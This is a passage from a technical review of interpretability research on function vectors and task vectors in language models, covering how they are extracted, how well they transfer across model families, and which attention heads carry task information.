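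A change in the form of the answer has a much larger effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for seven tasks from ordinary English prompts, prompts with French or Spanish answers, and multiple-choice questions, using Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Vectors for the same task from ordinary and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

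In one example, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed demonstrations of antonyms with demonstrations of English-to-French translation and ended with the query "salty". Without a vector, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and favoured the French for "salty". An antonym vector from ordinary English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French prompts raised the beginnings of French antonyms, such as "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised an opening bracket, the character that comes before an answer letter. So these vectors represent something more specific than "antonym", such as "antonym, written in French". The shift towards French was substantial in the two larger models and negligible in the two smaller ones, so a larger model's vector isn't necessarily more abstract.

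Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs stay similar when the format changes but the task doesn't. The heads they found were almost entirely different from the FV heads. The sum of the new heads' outputs, which the researchers call a concept vector, raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points regardless of the format it came from, but had very little effect in a zero-shot prompt. These models apparently have a more abstract representation of the task, but that representation alone isn't enough to make them perform it.

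The two sets of results are compatible because Todd and colleagues' 20 templates change labels and punctuation but always require the answer itself, in the same language as the original prompts. A function vector can work across those changes and still depend on the language and form of the answer.

### Is the vector just a list of likely answers?

A model's final step converts the last token's state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Todd and colleagues applied this step directly to function vectors in GPT-J and looked at the most probable tokens. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the past-tense vector gave verbs such as "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gave words connected with opposition, including "negate" and "counterpart", while the French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments.

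Hendel and colleagues found that a task vector can give words that describe the task. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for French-to-English translation gave "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. A vector can also work without giving such words. In Pythia 12B, the capitals vector gave mostly single letters and a few common words, even though task vectors for capitals reached 58% accuracy in that model.

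The readable cases suggest a simple explanation, which is that the vector raises the probability of every capital city and the model picks the right one. Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors that decode to the same top 100 words, with nearly the same probabilities, and using them as function vectors. Most of these failed:

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
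|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Capitals are the exception, and there the list of likely answers may explain much of the effect. For the other tasks, the vector must contain something that its top words don't capture. The last column is less informative because GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, so matching the probabilities of all 50,000 tokens leaves little freedom in the choice of vector, and some of the original effect should return.

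The vector's effect on each word's probability also depends on the query. With "South Africa" as the query, the capitals vector raised the log probability of the first part of "Pretoria" by 4.7, but raised that of "London", one of the top words in the vector itself, by only 1.3. The model's later layers evidently combine the vector with the query to produce the answer.

Nadaf found even less readable content in the vectors. Correct outputs made up 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 words on average, depending on the model, and the lists were incoherent even for tasks where the vector's accuracy exceeded 90%. These results may differ from Todd and colleagues' word lists partly because the two studies computed the vectors differently.

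### The argument from antonyms

There is another simple explanation to consider. Language models represent words as vectors, and related pairs often differ by a roughly constant amount, so that adding one fixed vector to a country's representation lands near its capital. A function vector might be just such an offset. Todd and colleagues argue that antonyms rule this out. If $w$ and $w'$ represent "big" and "small" and $v$ is the antonym offset, then both of these must hold:

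$$w + v = w' \qquad\text{and}\qquad w' + v = w$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and the two words would have to be identical. The same is true of longer cycles. An offset that turns each day of the week into the next would have to return to the starting day after seven steps, so $7v = 0$. Yet function vectors work on such tasks. Given "Sunday", GPT-J repeated "Sunday" without a vector, answered "Monday" with the "next item" vector, and answered "Saturday" with the "previous item" vector. Function vectors also lose their effect when researchers insert them in late layers, which is further evidence against a plain offset, since that should work at any depth.

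The argument excludes a constant offset, but a slightly more complicated rule could still handle antonyms. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, combined tasks with their inverses, so that a prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b". They then compared task vectors with ten demonstrations in Llama 7B:

| Two-way task | Ten demonstrations | Task vector |
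|---|---|---|
| Lower case ↔ upper case | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense ↔ "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Singular ↔ plural | 76% | 51% |
| English ↔ Italian | 70% | 47% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |

The task vectors for converting letters to upper case and to lower case scored 91% and 99% when each conversion was tested separately. On the combined task, the model usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case.

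Dong and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer, in which an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration. The model can then apply only a rank-one matrix $W$, one whose outputs all lie along a single line. For a two-way pair, $W$ must turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, so both lie on that line and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is either 1 or −1. If $c$ is 1, the model copies $x$, and if $c$ is −1, it reverses the sign of $x$, which Dong and colleagues identify with antonyms.

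On this account, antonyms are an unusually easy two-way task, and success on them is weak evidence of success on other two-way tasks. But the theory can't describe real models exactly, because a matrix whose outputs all lie on one line also couldn't give each country a different capital, and task vectors do that well. The measured failures in Llama 7B are stronger evidence than the theory's explanation of them. In that model, a single task vector often can't represent a rule whose direction depends on the query.

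### Adding and subtracting function vectors

If a model represents the parts of a task separately, it should be possible to build a vector for a new task out of existing ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and naming the first country's capital (Rome), then combined them into a vector that should produce the last country's capital (Paris):

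$$v^{*}_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{first-capital}} + v_{\text{last-copy}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

The subtraction removes "copy the first item", leaving "take the last item" and "name its capital". They built vectors for eight tasks this way and compared them with vectors extracted directly from demonstrations of each combined task. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on all queries, including those the model got wrong with demonstrations.

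| Task applied to the last item | GPT-J: combined | GPT-J: extracted | Llama 2 13B: combined | Llama 2 13B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: combined | Llama 2 70B: extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 7% | 2% | 17% | 26% | 47% | 43% |
| Capitalise | 76% | 64% | 70% | 63% | 95% | 93% |
| Country to capital | 60% | 15% | 37% | 73% | 94% | 91% |
| English to French | 6% | 16% | 12% | 32% | 17% | 13% |
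| Present to past | 29% | 18% | 24% | 22% | 94% | 93% |
| Singular to plural | 29% | 28% | 53% | 43% | 69% | 69% |
| Capitalise first letter | 95% | 76% | 89% | 89% | 68% | 60% |
| Product to company | 41% | 30% | 60% | 44% | 34% | 34% |

The combined vectors often worked at least as well as the extracted ones. For capitals in GPT-J, the combined vector scored 60%, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations. GPT-J could evidently select the last country and name its capital, but demonstrations of the whole task often failed to make it do so. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms, which would explain why the vectors for the two steps can be added.

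Averaged over the eight tasks, the combined vectors scored 43% in GPT-J, 45% in Llama 2 13B and 65% in Llama 2 70B, but individual tasks didn't improve steadily with size. On capital cities, the scores were 60%, 37% and 94%. The drop can't be because Llama 2 13B was unable to do the task, since it scored 86% with ten demonstrations and 73% with the extracted vector. The difference between model families might explain the drop, but it can't explain why the larger Llama 2 model did worse than the smaller one on capitalising the first letter and on matching products to companies.

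With vectors built by arithmetic, accuracy at translating the last item from English to French stayed low, at 6%, 12% and 17%, although accuracy with ten demonstrations rose from 45% to 75% and then 84%. Extracted vectors also did badly on this task, reaching only 13% in Llama 2 70B. The arithmetic therefore isn't the only problem, since even the largest model, which does the task well from demonstrations, doesn't yield a function vector that makes it do so without them.

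## How consistently the result holds across model families

The two founding papers together tested 11 models, all from EleutherAI or Meta. If function vectors and task vectors reflect how transformers learn from demonstrations, they should also work in other developers' models. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on up to 36 models, and for many combinations of model and task, the vectors recovered little of the accuracy that demonstrations give. The methods are therefore unreliable, but the models may still form such vectors, because a vector can also fail when a researcher extracts or inserts it badly.

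### What the survey covered

The models belong to 14 families from eight developers, counting each generation of Llama, Qwen and OLMo separately. The smallest is Qwen 2 1.5B and the largest is Qwen 2 72B. Eleven are further-trained versions of other models in the survey, so 25 were pretrained separately. The researchers could not test task vectors on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because of changes in a software library, so they tested that method on 29 models.

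| Parameters | Models tested with function vectors | Models tested with task vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 billion | 5 | 4 |
| 6–9 billion | 22 | 18 |
| 13–27 billion | 5 | 3 |
| 70–72 billion | 4 | 4 |

The 11 tasks all map one word to another. Three cover antonyms, past tenses and capitals, and the other eight are translations between English and French, Spanish, German or Italian, in both directions. The function-vector tests left out Italian and the task-vector tests left out German, so each method was tested on nine tasks, six of them translations.

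For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues used 50 test pairs per task. They inserted the vector at each layer, built it from 2 to 1,024 heads, and multiplied it by strengths from 0.5 to 64. A model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads has 2,048 settings, because each layer is tested with eight head counts and eight strengths. They also reported results for default settings close to those of Todd and colleagues, with the strength fixed at 1 and only two head counts (2 and 16, or 2 and 64 in models above 14 billion parameters). For task vectors, they searched only over layers.

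They divided the best accuracy by the same model's accuracy with five demonstrations. This slightly favours function vectors, because they built the vectors from prompts with ten demonstrations, which gave slightly higher accuracy on average. The table shows how many model-task pairs passed each level of recovery.

| Recovery of five-shot accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after search | Task vector |
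|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| Over 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| Over 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| Over 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors recovered at least half of the five-shot accuracy in fewer than half of the pairs. Searching over numbers of attention heads and strengths raised the share of pairs above 90% recovery from a fifth to about half, but about a quarter of the pairs stayed below 50% at every setting.

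### Why these figures look worse than those from 2023

Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that models reach with demonstrations, while in the survey only 35% of pairs passed 90%. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is an average, which can be high even if few tasks pass a strict threshold.

In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) tested Hendel and colleagues' method on eight text-classification tasks, using 30 demonstrations and models including Llama 2 13B. The last two columns below are calculated from their accuracy figures. "Share of gain" is the part of the improvement over zero-shot accuracy that the vector restores.

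| Task in Llama 2 13B | Zero-shot | With demonstrations | With task vector | Recovery | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AGNews) | 73.8% | 88.0% | 79.8% | 91% | 42% |
| Encyclopedia category (DBPedia) | 76.2% | 96.9% | 80.7% | 83% | 22% |
| Hate speech (HateSpeech18) | 55.2% | 77.4% | 71.5% | 92% | 73% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 61.2% | 94.4% | 83.2% | 88% | 66% |
| Sentiment, two levels (SST-2) | 66.6% | 94.8% | 82.8% | 87% | 57% |
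| Sentiment, five levels (SST-5) | 20.8% | 46.5% | 33.6% | 72% | 50% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 49.8% | 82.3% | 49.7% | 60% | 0% |
| Question type (TREC) | 69.6% | 83.4% | 73.8% | 89% | 31% |

Recovery averages 83%, within the 2023 range, but only two of the eight tasks pass 90%. By the survey's measure, this model would score 100% at the lowest threshold, 75% at the second, 25% at the third and 0% at the highest.

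The table also shows that recovery can overstate a vector's effect. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, the vector had no effect, yet recovery is 60% because guessing between two labels is right half the time. Averaged over the eight tasks, the vector restored only 43% of the accuracy that the demonstrations added. Recovery is less misleading for word-pair tasks, where zero-shot accuracy is usually low.

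The difference between averages and shares doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the survey's task-vector pairs, 31% had recovery of 50% or less, 15% between 50% and 75%, 19% between 75% and 90%, 19% between 90% and 100%, and 16% above 100%. Average recovery would be about 55% if every pair were at the bottom of its range, and about 79% if every pair were at the top, counting those above 100% as exactly 100%. So the survey's average was also below the 2023 figures, unless some vectors did much better than the demonstrations.

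Differences in the tasks probably explain part of this. Some of Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks only involved changing letters or picking an item from a list, and their vectors already did badly on some translations. The choice of model also matters. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that task vectors worked reasonably well on all the tasks in GPT-J, which both teams tested, but found that the vectors failed on many of the same tasks in Qwen 2 7B.

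### The effect of choosing the best of many settings

Da Silva and colleagues chose the best of 2,048 settings using the same 50 test pairs on which they reported its accuracy, which inflates the reported figure. With 50 pairs, a setting with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If ten such settings had independent errors, the best would score about 61% on average. The bias with 2,048 settings is hard to estimate because their errors aren't independent, since they share the same pairs and neighbouring layers often behave alike.

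Some of the improvement from default to searched settings is therefore probably due to chance. The comparison between the two methods is also uneven, since a task vector in a 32-layer model has only 32 possible settings. A separate development set, like the one Hendel and colleagues used, would have avoided this bias. But the bias can only make the vectors look better than they are, so it strengthens the evidence that they often fail. Da Silva and colleagues used only 50 pairs to limit the computation needed for the search, and argued that their conclusions depend on large differences in accuracy.

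### Where the vectors failed

Mistral 7B (version 0.3) shows that the result can depend heavily on how many attention heads are used to build the function vector. On capital cities, its vector had little effect until the researchers summed the outputs of 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512 heads. In GPT-J, two heads were nearly enough for the best result on the same task. A researcher who tried only 2 and 16 heads would have wrongly concluded that Mistral 7B has no function vector for capitals.

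Function vectors worked poorly for translation out of English in many models, though they did better when built from 64 or 128 heads than from 32 or fewer. Translation into English, antonyms, past tenses and capitals worked best with relatively few heads. Opiełka and colleagues found that a function vector can encode the language of the answer as well as the operation, which suggests an explanation. If separate heads supply these two parts, a vector built from a few heads could easily miss one. Strict scoring of translations is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak results, because it also lowers the five-shot accuracy to which the survey compares each vector.

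Further training, such as instruction tuning, improved function vectors but mostly left task vectors working the same or worse. Function vectors improved most in models whose base version had responded poorly to them, and the improvement was larger when the vector combined more heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may spread access to task information across more of the model. That alone wouldn't explain the task vector results, because a task vector should already include the contributions of all the heads up to its layer. The explanation would also need something else, such as information moving to later layers or other token positions.

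Task vectors were more dependable in larger models and worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. This is the survey's best evidence that larger models are more consistent. But all seven are Llama or Qwen models, and two are further-trained versions of others in the group. Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 13B are missing because the researchers couldn't test task vectors on those families.

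Function vectors showed no such consistency in large models. The survey presents results for individual models mostly in colour-coded charts, but its text describes function vectors as especially poor in Gemma 2 27B. Da Silva and colleagues also use the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B as one of their main examples of unreliable function vectors, although it is one of the seven models in which task vectors worked. Its state at the last token must therefore contain usable information about at least some of the tasks, even though function vectors don't transfer it reliably.

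Da Silva and colleagues found no link between the failures and the models' number of layers and heads, width, type of attention, vocabulary, context length or the other design features they compared. They noted that applying Gemma 2 9B's final decoding step to its early layers already gives one token a probability of nearly 1, which is unusual. Google trained that model by distillation, but distillation can't explain the poor result in Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained from scratch. The amount and quality of training data remain possible causes, but the survey included no models that differed only in their data.

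The survey found similar variation in a third technique, DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by comparing a model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer. Its developers had reported results only for the original LLaMA family. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in LLaMA 7B, made no difference in Llama 3 8B, and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. Because DoLa relies on different internal activity, these results are not direct evidence about task representations, but they suggest that tests on one model family poorly predict how well such techniques work in others.

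### Missing vectors or failed extraction

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that both methods rest on flawed assumptions about how transformers work. The methods' failures are reason enough for caution for a developer who wants a dependable way to control a model, whatever the cause. But the cause does matter when judging whether models share a mechanism.

A model may lack a transplantable task vector. It might never gather information about the task at the last token, and instead attend to the demonstrations again in later layers. Or it might represent the task at the last token in a form that works only with the rest of the prompt. Alternatively, a suitable vector may exist, but the researchers may have selected the wrong heads, inserted it too weakly or chosen the wrong layer.

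The survey contains evidence that extraction often causes the failures. Changing only the number of heads and the vector's strength turned many failures into successes, and chance selection is unlikely to explain all of them. Li and colleagues suspect that strength also explains why task vectors worked in Gemma 3 but function vectors didn't. The choice of heads may also cause failures. In GPT-J, a few heads had large effects on every task that Da Silva and colleagues tested, but in Llama 3.1 8B, the important heads varied from task to task. Todd and colleagues' method uses the same heads for every task, so it suits GPT-J better than Llama 3.1 8B.

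### Evidence from trained task vectors

If a model's later layers can't act on a single vector, no method of extracting one will help. Researchers can test whether those layers can do so by training a vector directly. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* describes adding a vector to the last token's state and adjusting the vector's entries step by step to make the right answer more probable. The tests covered capital cities, antonyms, capitalising a word's first letter and four text-classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. With eight demonstrations and no vector, the model scored just under 80%.

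| Where the vector goes | Extracted task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

Layer 16 may not be the best layer for the extracted vectors, but the trained vector was more accurate at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B can evidently perform these tasks from one added vector, so an inability to use such a vector doesn't explain the extracted vectors' poor results. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* also reports that trained vectors raised the accuracy of larger models, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B, to about the level they reach with demonstrations.

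However, a trained vector may differ from anything the model forms from the demonstrations in a prompt, because training uses far more examples. For antonyms, the researchers used 240 word pairs to adjust the vector and another 160 to decide when to stop, compared with eight demonstrations for the extracted vectors. A trained vector also works nearly as well at the fourth token as at the last, although extracted vectors have almost no effect at the fourth. Training can apparently find ways to steer the model that the model doesn't normally use for in-context learning.

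A trained vector may also partly encode the list of allowed answers. The vector for SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46% on RTE, a similar task that shares the labels "true" and "false". It scored at most 1.3% on the five other tasks. The vectors for SNLI and RTE also pointed in more similar directions than those for tasks with different labels. Training can improve a vector's score by encoding the labels, which has little to do with reading demonstrations, although the labels alone don't determine the right answer to each query.

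Later layers seem to use a trained vector in only partly the same way across models. In all eight models tested, disabling the 10% of later attention heads that mattered most for the vector's effect reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number at random. The researchers then passed the vector through the value and output matrices of all the later heads, summed the results and inserted the sum in place of the original vector. This restored much of the vector's effect in five models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B.

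### Evidence from better extraction

Kwon and colleagues kept closer to the original idea, because their method learns from the model's own response to demonstrations rather than from correct answers. They drop the assumption that one vector should work for every query. Let $h(x)$ be the last token's state at the final layer when the model sees only the query $x$, and $h_S(x)$ the same state when demonstrations $S$ come first. Their vector for each query is

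$$v(x) = W h(x)$$

where the matrix $W$ predicts what the demonstrations would add. To find it, they run the model with and without demonstrations on 256 unlabelled queries $x_i$ and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{256} \big\|h_S(x_i)-h(x_i)-W h(x_i)\big\|^2 + \rho\,\|W\|^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second, weighted by $\rho$, keeps the entries of $W$ small, which is necessary because $W$ has far more entries than the 256 queries can determine. The solution has a closed form, so $W$ can be computed without iterative training.

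In Llama 2 13B, this method restored 85% of the improvement from demonstrations on the eight classification tasks, compared with 43% for Hendel and colleagues' task vectors and 4% for function vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 38% and 17%. It also had the highest average accuracy of the vector methods in Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B. It restored 68% of the improvement in Qwen 2.5 7B and 71% in Qwen 2.5 72B, so a tenfold increase in size made little difference within that family.

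These results show that the older methods miss much of what demonstrations do to the model's state. The results are weaker evidence for a hidden task vector, because the new method is much more flexible. In Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ has about 17 million entries, compared with 4,096 for a task vector. The new method also acts after the final layer, where the model only has to compute the probabilities of the next word. A task vector is supposed to give the model a task to carry out, but the new method can imitate the result of in-context learning without doing so.

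When Kwon and colleagues adapted their method to apply vectors from Qwen 2.5 72B to Qwen 2.5 7B, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%, matching the larger model's accuracy with its own vectors. But on classifying questions, where the larger model does worse than the smaller one with demonstrations, the transfer lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%. The smaller model seems to have reproduced the larger model's answers, including its mistakes, which could happen even if the two models represent tasks quite differently.

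In *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a separate small language model to generate a new vector for each query, and add that vector to every layer of the main model. They report strong accuracy in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, including on tasks left out of training. However, the small model also reads the query and could work out part of the answer, so these results are weak evidence of what the main model extracts from demonstrations.

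The evidence favours failed extraction as the explanation for many of the survey's failures, especially where a task vector works and a function vector doesn't. It can't rule out that some models lack a suitable vector for some tasks. A good test would be to train a vector in Gemma 2 27B for the survey's word-pair tasks. If even that failed, the later layers probably couldn't use a single vector for those tasks. If it worked, researchers would still need to check whether demonstrations produce a similar vector.

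### Newer, larger and mixture-of-experts models

The survey's newest models date from late 2024. Later tests extend the evidence to Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion. The survey includes only four models of around 70 billion parameters, all from Meta or Alibaba, and none between 27 and 70 billion.

All 36 models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all of a layer's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many perceptrons. Such a model could still gather information about the task at the last token, since its attention heads can work in the usual way, but an inserted vector might also change which perceptrons the model selects. The survey gives no evidence about how that would affect a transplant. It also gives no evidence about closed models, because both methods require access to a model's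 internal activity.

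## How many attention heads carry the task

In GPT-J, two attention heads are nearly enough to build the best function vector for the capital-cities task, while Mistral 7B needs 128 or more. This difference is hard to reconcile with the usual description of function vectors, in which a small, fixed group of heads carries the task to the last token.

Todd and colleagues claim that the average outputs of a few attention heads, a small fraction of the model's total, add up to a vector that works when transplanted, and that the same heads serve every task. Their claim is about which heads are enough for a transplant, not how many carry information about the task.

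Comparing models also requires a definition of "enough". Suppose a researcher ranks a model's $N$ heads by average indirect effect, builds a vector from the top $k$ heads for each value of $k$, and measures its accuracy $A(k)$. One reasonable minimum is the smallest $k$ that reaches 90% of the best accuracy:

$$k^{*} = \min\{\,k : A(k) \ge 0.9\,\max_{j} A(j)\,\}$$

As the total number of heads $N$ grows, the number that carry the task, $k^{*}$, could stay fixed or grow in proportion to $N$. If 10 heads carry the task in GPT-J, Llama 2 70B would use 10 in the first case and 114 in the second.

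### Where the 2% comes from

The table shows how many heads Todd and colleagues used in each model. The last column gives the number that would match GPT-J's share exactly.

| Model | Heads used | Heads in total | Share | Number at GPT-J's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 | 448 | 2.2% | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 1,024 | 2.0% | 23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50 | 1,600 | 3.1% | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 | 2,816 | 1.8% | 63 |
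| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 5,120 | 2.0% | 114 |

The share of heads used stays between 1.8% and 3.1% while the total number of heads grows more than elevenfold, because the researchers chose it that way. In GPT-J, they varied the number of heads used and measured zero-shot accuracy on 18 tasks. Accuracy levelled off at around ten heads for most tasks, though it kept improving for some. For the larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the total. The results show that 2–3% of the heads can produce a working vector in these models, but not whether fewer would be enough or more would work better.

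Later researchers instead used the same number of heads in every model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used 20 in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, which is 3.9% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 2.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* used 100 for its function vectors, which is five times the number Todd and colleagues used for Llama 2 7B and 15% of all heads in Llama 3.2 3B.

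Heads also differ in width between models. GPT-J divides a residual stream of 4,096 numbers among 16 heads per layer, so each head is 256 wide, twice the width of a head in Llama 2 7B. Ten heads in GPT-J therefore have the same combined width as 20 in Llama 2 7B. Part of the apparent growth in the number of heads may only reflect narrower heads.

### Few strong heads or many weak ones

The effects of individual heads fall off steeply. In Llama 3.1 8B, Davidson and colleagues measured an average indirect effect of 1.4 percentage points for the top 20 heads, while the median effect was about 0.0001 points. Opiełka and colleagues also found that most heads' effects cluster at zero, with a long tail of larger ones. But many small effects can add up, so the steep drop alone doesn't determine how many heads a good vector needs.

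In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) ranked the attention heads in Llama 3 8B by how strongly their outputs point towards the possible answers, and built vectors from the top 1% to 10%. Accuracy on text classification rose until the vectors included about 7% of heads, or roughly 70. They conclude that heads throughout the range contribute, rather than a few exceptional ones.

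*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports a different pattern in a model that handles both images and text. Accuracy peaked with 6 to 12 heads and declined as more were added, which the researchers attribute to noise from less informative heads. They ranked the heads separately for each relation, which may help explain why so few were enough.

Changing the number of heads usually changes the vector's magnitude too. A larger vector can have a stronger effect on later layers even if the extra heads add no new information. Davidson and colleagues saw this effect when they inserted two function vectors for the same task, one from demonstrations and one from written instructions. The pair usually worked better than either alone, but in some models, inserting one of them twice worked about as well.

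The strongest head's average indirect effect shrinks in larger models, from 0.053 in GPT-J to 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Larger models may therefore spread the task over more heads. However, on the six main tasks, Llama 2 70B gets 52% of shuffled-label prompts right without any intervention, compared with 39% for GPT-J. That leaves about a fifth less room for improvement, which could account for much of the 30% drop between the two models.

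### Whether different tasks share their heads

Todd and colleagues mapped indirect effects for each task in GPT-J and found that the heads with large effects were fairly consistent across tasks. But in Llama 3.1 8B, Da Silva and colleagues found that these heads vary by task. Todd and colleagues selected heads by their average effect over tasks, which favours shared heads. This may be why some tasks in GPT-J kept improving beyond ten heads.

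Averaging over more tasks strengthens this preference because it further dilutes a specialised head's effect. Yin and Steinhardt used 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, which also makes the estimates less noisy.

Changing the form of the answer seems to affect which heads are involved less than it affects the vectors. Opiełka and colleagues patched heads' outputs from ordinary prompts into multiple-choice prompts and again identified the same FV heads. Yet function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal, so finding the same heads in two settings doesn't mean that they carry the same representation.

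### Heads found from written instructions

A prompt can also describe the task in words, as in "Map a country to its capital city". If FV heads represent tasks in general, they should matter for these prompts too. Davidson and colleagues tested this on about 50 tasks in 12 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had Llama 3.1 405B write the instructions and kept the five that worked best for each task and model.

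Measuring an indirect effect requires an uninformative prompt, but an instruction has no labels to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with random-looking tokens, an unrelated passage of real text or an instruction for another task. They roughly matched each replacement to the original in length and in the probability the model assigned it. They measured each head's indirect effect in the usual way and averaged it over the three kinds. The sum of the top 20 heads' outputs raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

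Most of these heads were not the ones found from demonstrations. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, and the counts were the same in the instruction-tuned versions. Two random lists would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is well above chance. The smaller overlap in the larger model is weak evidence of a trend with size, because 20 heads are 3% of the total in the 3B model and 2% in the 8B model, and because Meta used distillation to train the 3B model.

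Davidson and colleagues then measured each group of 20 heads in both settings. The table gives the average indirect effect in percentage points.

| Heads found from | Effect measured with | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Demonstrations | Instructions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
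| Instructions | Instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Instructions | Demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Demonstrations produce a few heads with strong effects, while instructions spread the effect across more heads. The median effect is smaller with demonstrations than with instructions. Heads found from instructions also help when the prompt contains demonstrations, and in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B they help slightly more with demonstrations than with instructions. Heads found from demonstrations lose most of their effect when the prompt contains an instruction instead.

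Mixed vectors mostly showed the same asymmetry. Using the instruction heads' outputs on demonstration prompts usually reduced accuracy less than using the demonstration heads' outputs on instruction prompts. Vectors built from the lowest-ranked heads were no better than no vector, so the choice of heads matters.

Post-training made the instruction vectors more effective. In OLMo 2 7B, they improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on human preferences, but the final reinforcement learning stage changed little. When Davidson and colleagues inserted vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models, accuracy improved greatly in three base models, but not in the Llama 3.2 models. Those three could evidently use a more effective instruction vector than they produced themselves.

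### Recognising the possible answers and choosing one

To label a film review, a model has to identify "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers and choose the one that fits. Yang and colleagues called these two abilities task recognition and task learning, and looked for separate attention heads responsible for each.

A model scores a possible next token by comparing its final state with an output vector for that token. Let $W_y$ be the output vector for label $y$, and $a$ a head's output at the last token. The label vectors span a small space, and $P$ projects $a$ onto it. The head's recognition score is the length of this projection:

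$$R(a) = \lVert P a \rVert$$

Its learning score measures how far the output favours the right label $y^{*}$ over the wrong ones, relative to the size of the projection:

$$L(a) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y \neq y^{*}}\; a\cdot(W_{y^{*}} - W_{y})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

A head that raises the scores of "positive" and "negative" equally can have a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero.

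Yang and colleagues tested the distinction on seven text-classification datasets by disabling the top 3% of each kind of head. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads reduced this share only slightly but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model more often chose a valid but wrong label. The pattern was similar in five other models, including Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B.

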